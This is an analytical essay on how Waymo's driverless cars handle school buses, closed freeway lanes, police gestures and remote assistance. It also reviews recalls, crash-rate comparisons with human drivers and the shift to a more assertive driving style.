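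The cars had therefore detected the problem and had a workable rule for it, but too many of them requested help at once. Tandon and colleagues mention a company with 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, so several hundred simultaneous requests would create the kind of queue described earlier. More staff would shorten the queue, but reducing the cars' need for help would be better. A car that planned around other drivers' reactions, or had learned from recordings how people take turns at a dark junction, could more often proceed without requesting help.

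After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, killed three people and put 14 in hospital in 2026, a Waymo stopped in the road and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. Responders eventually steered the car away by hand. Tandon and colleagues attribute the failure to perception and planning. The published facts are consistent with the car never having recognised the emergency vehicle, or with it having recognised the vehicle but classed every way out as unsafe, which would be a case of the freezing robot problem.

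The remedy depends on why the car did not move. If it recognised the emergency vehicle and had room to move, giving even slight weight to the people waiting for help would have been enough to make it move out of the way, as in the earlier ambulance example. If it found no safe path because people were standing nearby, it needed to predict that they would step aside. If it had not recognised the vehicle, only better detection or an instruction from someone at the scene could have helped.

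Engineers could also program cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles. Waymo had already done this, and in the autumn of 2025 the feature caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

### How a rule about not blocking buses sent cars past them

Waymo filed four recalls relevant to these failures between December 2025 and November 2026. They are the most informative evidence available because a company that files a recall must describe the fault to the regulator, NHTSA.

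| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software, installed before the filing |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No final remedy yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | New software, installed before the filing |

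American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025 after media reports, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), describes the incident that prompted the investigation. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and crossed in front of it, near children who were getting off. It then turned left around the bus and passed the stop arm on the other side.

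NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its software includes features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

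Changing the predictor, for better or worse, can make a harmless feature dangerous. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 20 points for passing the bus and 40 for impeding a priority vehicle. The car will pass the bus whenever it estimates a greater than 50% chance that it is impeding a priority vehicle. If the old predictor put that chance at 20% and the new one puts it at 70%, a car that used to wait will now go, even though the penalties haven't changed.

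The car had detected the bus, since the car was stopping or had already stopped. But it wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do, and its priorities allowed that mistake to override the stop arm. Waymo changed the priorities so that the car no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with active signals. When the stop arm has strict priority, as in a ranked rulebook, the car's estimate of whether it is blocking the bus doesn't affect whether it stays stopped.

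Fixed rules were therefore the right way to address this fault. Giving weight to the bus's progress came close to causing it, because the car drove past the children to avoid delaying their bus.

The first event Waymo traced to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and all the affected cars had new software by 17 November, 56 days after the first event. Waymo knew of no collisions, but it knew of 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November. When the company announced the recall in December, it said the updates had already meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

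### A remote assistant answers "No"

The incidents continued on 12 January 2026, when a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction. An oncoming Waymo stopped for it. According to School Bus Fleet, the weather was clear, and several other vehicles illegally passed the bus while the Waymo waited.

Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

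November's software change could not have prevented this, because the car was not moving to get out of anyone's way. It had stopped correctly and, because its software was uncertain, consulted a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Forty days earlier, NHTSA had sent Waymo a letter asking what role remote assistance played around school buses and what criteria determined whether an assistant could let a car proceed.

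The car might have done better to treat the assistant's answer as evidence rather than permission. If the car had been 90% sure that the signals were active, and assistants answered such questions correctly 95% of the time, a "No" would still have left a 32% chance that the signals were active. Waiting longer would have delayed the passenger by perhaps a minute, so the car should have stayed where it was or asked a second person.

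Learning from other drivers would have made matters worse, because a policy that imitated the traffic on East Oltorf Street that afternoon would have passed the bus without asking anyone.

Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations by Waymo's cars and asked the company to stop operating near schools. Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what should make a company suspend operations once it has proof that its software is breaking traffic rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

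Waymo argues that human drivers pass school buses too, and its safety board considered how often they do before deciding on the recall. But every car with the faulty release shared the fault, whereas one human driver who passes a bus does not cause thousands of others to do the same. The district asked for a pause only while school buses were running, which seems a modest request to make before Waymo knew that the fix had worked.

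### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software.

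Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year then passed before the query. If incidents had continued at an unchanged rate, around four-fifths of them would have come after the fix, even allowing for the summer holidays. The rate could therefore have fallen a lot, although the fix did not end the problem.

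Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post that draws on the agency's filing. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, and schools were closed for part of that time. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo that passed an Austin school bus stopped for students on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

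The query is also supposed to determine what caused the later incidents. If most resemble the one on East Oltorf Street, Waymo needs to change how it uses remote assistants. If the cars are still moving off by themselves, the new ranking has gaps. A monthly count of the stopped buses the cars met would show whether the rate of incidents had fallen. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of these encounters.

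### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars were driving into freeway construction zones well before California's ban. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

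Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This wording leaves open how much each fault contributed. For example, a car could rank the hazards wrongly and swerve between cones to get away from a slow lorry, or it could mistake the cones for stray debris and fail to recognise that they mark a construction zone.

Waymo updated its software to recognize construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards and slow the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and give remote assistants more scope to help. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

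The failures returned in the autumn. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo met a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo tried to overtake and went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

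On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The agency cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars could still use surface streets, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes.

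Waymo then suspended freeway service in all five areas that had it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 19 November, the company filed its recall over closed lanes. It told reporters that in unusual circumstances its cars may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, and that this had caused no collisions or injuries. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways until it had one.

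The cars needed a second fix within months, so the first one missed something. But the July filing does not include the number of closures the cars handled correctly, and without that number for both periods, nobody can tell whether they improved.

For closed lanes, the most useful approach is again a fixed rule, under which the AV treats a row of cones as a wall unless crossing it is the only way to avoid a crash. The AV must recognise the cones to follow this rule, and that depends partly on its training data. The traffic break is harder to cover with a rule about objects, because the police car leaves open road on either side of it. Human drivers stay behind the police car because they understand that the officer is holding everyone back. An AV could learn this from recordings, but traffic breaks are rare, so engineers would probably have to simulate them or write a rule against overtaking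 a police car with its lights on.

### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo's other November recall concerned junctions where a person is directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

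A human driver stopped by an officer stays put even if a bus passes between them. The Waymo had recognized the instruction but apparently stopped following it when it could no longer detect the officer. Better gesture recognition would not have helped while the officer was out of sight. The software needed to keep following the instruction until the officer released the car. This case also calls for a fixed rule, which developers could test in simulation by hiding officers behind passing vehicles.

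Even recognising a gesture is difficult. Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that identified traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time but took about 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 9 metres. The network was tested in controlled conditions on a small set of standard gestures, and nobody knows how well it would work in smoke, in heavy rain or when other people partly block its view of the officer. Models that combine images with language are better at using context but still have trouble recognising pedestrians' moving gestures.

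Whether 97% is good enough depends on the gesture. Suppose wrongly entering the junction is as bad as a 1,000-second delay, and wrongly waiting causes a 20-second delay.

- If the gesture looks like "stop", the car should stop when there is more than a 2% chance that it means stop.
- If it looks like "come through", the car should go only when it is more than 98% sure.

A network confidence of 97% is therefore high enough to justify stopping a car, but not to justify sending it through a red light. An AV that relied on the network would stop when an officer held up a hand but would not move when she beckoned it forward. Police in San Francisco complained of something similar. Cars stood in traffic, and officers could not get them to move forward without going through the company's remote staff.

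The car also has to determine whether the person has authority to direct it. The family who waved a driverless car on had none, but accepting their offer would have been sensible. A man in a reflective vest may be a road worker, or someone who wants to stop the car and harass its passenger. Tandon and colleagues propose that the software estimate the probability of what the gesture means and the probability that the person is authorized to give it, then pass both to the planner. If these are 97% for the gesture and 90% for the officer's authority, the probability that the instruction is valid is only about 87%.

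An independent review by the testing company TÜV SÜD found that certain robotaxis now respond to traffic police gestures. But the November recall involved a car that did respond, so tests of this ability need to cover the whole encounter, not only the first signal.

### Other ways to instruct a car

When a gesture fails, an officer can phone the operator, but she has to identify the car and explain the scene, and the person who answers then has to pass an instruction to the software. Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, requires operators to run a dedicated emergency line and fit a two-way voice link to each car from July 2026. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request. At the Austin shooting, such a request could have kept other robotaxis away, but it might not have moved the one already blocking the road.

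An officer who reaches the company may still be unable to get the car moved. According to Tandon and colleagues, one robotaxi company told American lawmakers that its remote staff only advise the software when it requests help and never steer or drive. This protects the public from a careless remote driver, but it also means that an officer's request depends on software that has already failed to interpret her instructions. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistants.

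Remote help is also poorly suited to high speeds. A car doing 105 km/h travels almost 300 metres in the ten seconds that a quick reply might take, so it would be well inside a construction zone before anyone answered. The car therefore has to avoid entering a closed lane on its own, though remote help can get it out afterwards.

Some companies already use teleoperation on public roads, giving the remote driver a wheel, pedals and a 360-degree camera view. It would suit a car stuck in front of an ambulance that needs to move a few metres, provided the connection holds. A power cut or a large crowd may overload the mobile network just when many cars need help, so responders also need a simple way to move a car themselves, as they did in Austin.

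Digital closure notices can reach a car before it gets to the cones. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange gives road agencies a common format for publishing lane closures and detours in real time. Coverage is limited because it depends on each agency taking part. The Phoenix closures had been planned, so an accurate notice could have kept those cars off the ramps even though they did not respond to the signs.

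Notices work best as a second check alongside the cameras. Suppose the cameras miss 2% of closures and the notices cover 70%. If the two failures are unrelated, a car that stays out when either source indicates a closure will miss only 0.6% of them. However, it will also avoid reopened lanes until someone updates the notice. A traffic break would not appear in any of this data unless the police car broadcast its position and what it was doing.

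## Does driving more like a person make the roads safer?

Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers when they had a reputation for extreme caution, and they still do now that the company has made them more assertive. The crash record therefore gives little reason to prefer either style. Assertive driving may make an AV easier for other road users to understand and less likely to delay them, but nobody has shown that copying drivers' rule-breaking makes the roads safer.

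### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact hub, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes causing injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
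|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts, with the human figures taken as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Chance still cannot explain reductions of this size.

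*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its researchers examined 736 crashes involving several companies' AVs between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

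### What the human benchmark includes

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in these areas, including people who are drunk, tired or distracted. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that the comparison also includes very old cars without modern safety technology. This comparison helps show whether Waymo's cars improve on today's traffic, but it cannot show whether they match Britain's "careful and competent" driver. That would require a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says nobody has good data on how far they drive.

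Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most. Between its December 2025 and June 2026 figures, the human injury-crash rate for San Francisco fell from 7.47 to 6.71 per million miles. This is probably because Waymo's cars had spread into quieter districts, not because human drivers became 10% safer in six months.

This weighting may partly explain why the two assessments differ over San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS figure also covers earlier years and includes crashes that damaged vehicles without hurting anyone. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

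Reporting rules distort the comparison in the other direction. AV companies have to report every injury crash, but about 32% of those involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figures to account for them. Without that correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The mismatch is worse for minor crashes. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and few people would call the police about such a crash. Comparing a company's raw crash count with police statistics therefore makes AVs look much more dangerous than they are. A 2025 change to the federal rules brought the thresholds for reporting property damage closer together, but companies still report more consistently than people do.

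The human figures leave out freeways, where Waymo suspended service in November, so they can't be used to compare the cars with human drivers there. The cars also drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, as analysts told Quartz (2026), and none of the five areas gets much snow.

### Hit from behind

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, though Waymo's cars still have fewer of them per mile. This category, one of 11 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), includes both hitting the car in front and being hit by the car behind.

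Waymo's counting method makes it possible to roughly separate the crashes in which its cars hit someone from behind from those in which they were hit. Its human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, so when one person runs into the back of another, the benchmark gains two vehicles, the one that hit and the one that was hit. About half of the expected 169, or 85, would therefore be cars hit from behind. If Waymo's cars never ran into anyone and other drivers hit them as often as they hit each other, Waymo would have about 85 of these crashes, close to the 88 it had.

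The 48% reduction could therefore come almost entirely from Waymo's cars not running into the car ahead, so it isn't evidence that other drivers hit them less often. Airbag data fit this reading, because front airbags mostly protect people in the car that does the hitting. Of the crashes where any airbag went off, Waymo's own airbags went off in about a sixth, compared with two-thirds for the human benchmark.

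Two complications suggest that drivers may hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so the same number of impacts would produce fewer injuries. Also, without the correction for unreported crashes, the figure of 85 would be about 57.

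Neither problem affects the comparison of airbag crashes, because an airbag can go off in the other car even when the Waymo is empty, and Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes. Halving the benchmark gives 28 or 29 expected crashes, and Waymo had 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An AV can get hit because it brakes in a way the driver behind does not expect. Suppose she is following it at 50 km/h, 14 metres or about one second behind, and takes 1.5 seconds to respond before braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the AV brakes equally hard for a plastic bag, she hits it at about 32 km/h. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, she never gets closer than about 7 metres. She is following too closely and would usually be responsible for the crash, but the AV could have prevented it by recognising the bag or by slowing earlier and more gently.

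### What a low crash rate leaves open

Reductions of over 90% in pedestrian and intersection crashes do not show that people understand these cars. A car that senses in every direction, keeps to the speed limit and never gets tired would avoid most such crashes even if nobody could tell what it was about to do. A car that waits until everyone else has gone would also avoid most of them, but it would delay other road users.

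Waymo's record also includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If two drivers had hit each other while swerving around the Waymos stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic lights, the company's figures would not have included the crash. The human benchmark has the same gap, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out crashes that a vehicle causes without touching anything.

Researchers sometimes also cite disengagements, in which a test driver takes over or the software hands back control, as evidence of poor communication. Li and colleagues write that more than 31% of AV disengagements are linked to failures to anticipate other road users or to unwanted manoeuvres. Their source is the disengagement reports that companies filed with the California DMV for 2024, but they do not explain how they got the 31% figure from those reports.

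The 31% figure is weak evidence even if the arithmetic is right. Companies describe each disengagement in their own words, so someone had to decide which descriptions belonged in the category. A disengagement described as an unwanted manoeuvre could be a badly judged merge or a car drifting in its lane on an empty road. The share can also rise when nothing gets worse. If 31 of 100 disengagements involve other people and engineers eliminate 40 of the rest, the share rises to 52%. The 31% therefore does not measure the proportion of failures caused by people and AVs misreading each other, and it cannot be compared with a crash rate.

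### How drivers change around AVs

Drivers may treat an AV differently from another person's car, which could affect delays and crashes. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun, Ge and Qu that found drivers less considerate towards AVs than towards other people. But in the narrow-road simulator study described earlier, drivers treated "automated" and "human-driven" cars alike. Drivers may therefore be less courteous to an AV when they have a choice, but still respond mainly to its movement when they might collide with it.

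Scarì and colleagues found that research on drivers' responses to AVs relies mostly on simulators and usually uses an "AV" that cannot react, as in the crossing studies described earlier. Brown's footage shows real AVs, but not how people usually adapt to them.

Developers of planners that predict people's reactions seldom study how drivers adapt to AVs. Many test their software only against simulated drivers. Sadigh and colleagues tested their influential planner with eight participants, who watched the road from above, and the systematic results covered little more than whether each person yielded. In a later study, 24 people rated how safe and comfortable they felt at intersections, but each encountered the AV only three times, too few to show whether drivers learn to follow an AV at a greater distance, cut in front of it or trust it to stop.

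### From hesitant to "confidently assertive"

Passengers and other drivers noticed in 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving differently. In September, a driver in San Francisco saw two of them zigzag between lanes in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes, according to The Wall Street Journal. *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (electrive, 2025) reports that the cars hesitated less, passed obstacles more closely and overtook more quickly.

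Waymo confirmed the change. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city is so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The company also argues that assertiveness makes its cars more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

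Some of the complaints are about comfort. A passenger who otherwise liked the change told reporters that the cars sometimes got closer to another vehicle than a human driver would. Other complaints are about pressure on people outside the car. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. The rest are about breaking the law, including illegal U-turns and "California stops", in which a car slows at a stop sign but doesn't fully stop.

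Police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because state law required a human driver to receive it. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reports that a law taking effect in July 2026 would make companies responsible for such violations. Waymo has confirmed the more assertive style, but this does not establish that engineers intended the U-turn, which could equally have been a mistake.

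The most recent crash figures do not suggest that the new style made injuries much more common. Subtracting Waymo's December 2025 totals from its June 2026 totals leaves about 61 injury crashes in 100.6 million miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 before. The reduction relative to human drivers was 83%, compared with 82% before. For rear-end injury crashes, the reduction was 54%, compared with 44% before, but that difference could be due to chance.

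This before-and-after comparison is crude because the cars had already become more assertive during 2025, the June totals include Atlanta for the first time, and the software changed in many other ways. The comparison can rule out a large rise in injuries but not a small one, and it provides no evidence that assertiveness made the cars safer. Waymo said it made the change because passive cars get in the way, but it has not published figures on how much less its cars get in the way now.

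### What ReD models

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a virtual human driver called ReD, short for Reference Driver. ReD is a benchmark for how well the company's cars avoid crashes, and does not drive them (Waymo, 2026). Carmakers use crash dummies in a similar way to test how well a vehicle protects people. An earlier benchmark, NIEON, modelled when an unimpaired driver who was watching the conflict would react. ReD also models whether the driver then brakes, swerves or does both.

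The method comes from *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. They built a simulated driver with human limitations. It judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow, and cannot detect very slow growth. It then predicts several possible paths for the vehicle. At first it assumes that paths obeying traffic norms, such as staying in lane, are more likely, but it relaxes this assumption once the vehicle starts to break those norms.

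The simulated driver keeps to its plan while events match its expectations. When a collision starts to look likely, a measure of surprise builds up, and once this passes a threshold, the driver considers new plans. It can compare only a limited number, and picks the one that best balances avoiding a crash, keeping a safety margin, staying in lane, maintaining speed and not braking or steering harshly.

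In one simulation, the driver was following a car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds when that car braked hard. The driver began to slow 1.4 seconds later, after taking 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 for surprise to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move a foot between the pedals.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming vehicle crosses into their lane. They then tested it with the same settings in a third situation, where a car turned into the driver's path at an intersection. In the hardest version of the oncoming-vehicle test, most human participants crashed in the simulator, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the model evaluated ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

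The model reproduces people's failures as well as their skill, so it is a realistic standard but not a demanding one. A car that matches ReD avoids the crashes an attentive person would probably avoid, but it might still have crashes that a faster-reacting machine could prevent. Waymo's announcement describes ReD as careful and competent but does not report how the Waymo Driver performed against it.

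ReD is also a poor test of communication. Schumann and colleagues assume that the other vehicle does not react to the driver, so their tests involve no negotiation over who goes first. Most of the same researchers have built a separate model of that negotiation. In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues describe it as simulating two road users who interact over the same space, which is closer to what happens on the narrow road.

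### Three meanings of "human-like"

People arguing about human-like AVs often confuse being readable, being careful and copying what drivers usually do. At a four-way stop, a readable car slows steadily, stops, and sets off promptly on its turn, so that everyone can tell what it is doing. A careful car notices a child on the corner and waits. A car that copies local drivers rolls through at 10 km/h because most of them do.

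The evidence favours making AVs' intentions easy to read. People cross sooner when a car brakes early, and they struggle with cars that start, stop and start again. Much of what Waymo calls assertiveness could help, because taking a turn promptly is legal and lets others know what to expect. Creeping towards someone who is still crossing is also easy to read, but it signals that they should hurry, which is unfair to people who walk slowly.

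Carefulness is the right standard for avoiding crashes, and AVs should exceed it where they can. A person needs over a second to respond to sudden braking, and there is no reason for an AV to take that long. But because a human driver behind it will react more slowly, the AV's quick reactions work best when it also slows early enough to brake gently.

The best argument for copying common rule-breaking is that a car that obeys every rule may surprise people. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign could hit it when it stops completely. But rear-end crash figures don't clearly show that Waymo's cars are hit this way more often than human drivers are, and slowing early would reduce the risk without breaking the law. A rolling stop also removes the pause that a pedestrian uses to decide whether she can cross. Where obeying a rule causes trouble, a narrow written exception,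 like the one for overtaking a slow cyclist, is safer than copying drivers' habits.

### Measuring the effect on other people

Measures of the burden an AV places on the people around it could supplement crash data. Scarì and colleagues sort such measures into four groups: how an encounter affects people, how they perceive the AV, how much effort the encounter takes and how capable the AV is. In a simulated motorway merge, the researchers recorded how safe drivers felt, how aggressive and predictable they found the other vehicle, how hard they had to work and whether the merge succeeded. The researchers used encounters between two human drivers as the baseline.

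Some of these measures require questionnaires, but an AV's sensors could supply others on every trip:

- how many seconds other people lose because of the AV
- how often the driver behind has to brake hard
- how often the AV sets off and then stops again
- how often a pedestrian starts to cross and turns back.

Small delays add up. Waymo's cars complete about 51,000 rides a day in California, according to Hubbard. If each ride delayed other road users by a total of 10 seconds, they would lose about 140 hours a day. Nobody outside the company knows whether the real figure is higher or lower, or how it compares with the delay human taxi drivers cause.

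Such events are also far more common than injuries, so researchers could use them to learn much sooner whether a change in driving style helps. Waymo could run a more cautious and a more assertive version of its software on alternate days in the same districts, with both versions obeying traffic law and keeping enough room to stop. If the assertive version saved time without making more drivers behind it brake hard or more pedestrians turn back, the company would have evidence for its claim that passive cars are disruptive. If more pedestrians turned back, the assertive version would be saving passengers time by intimidating people on foot.
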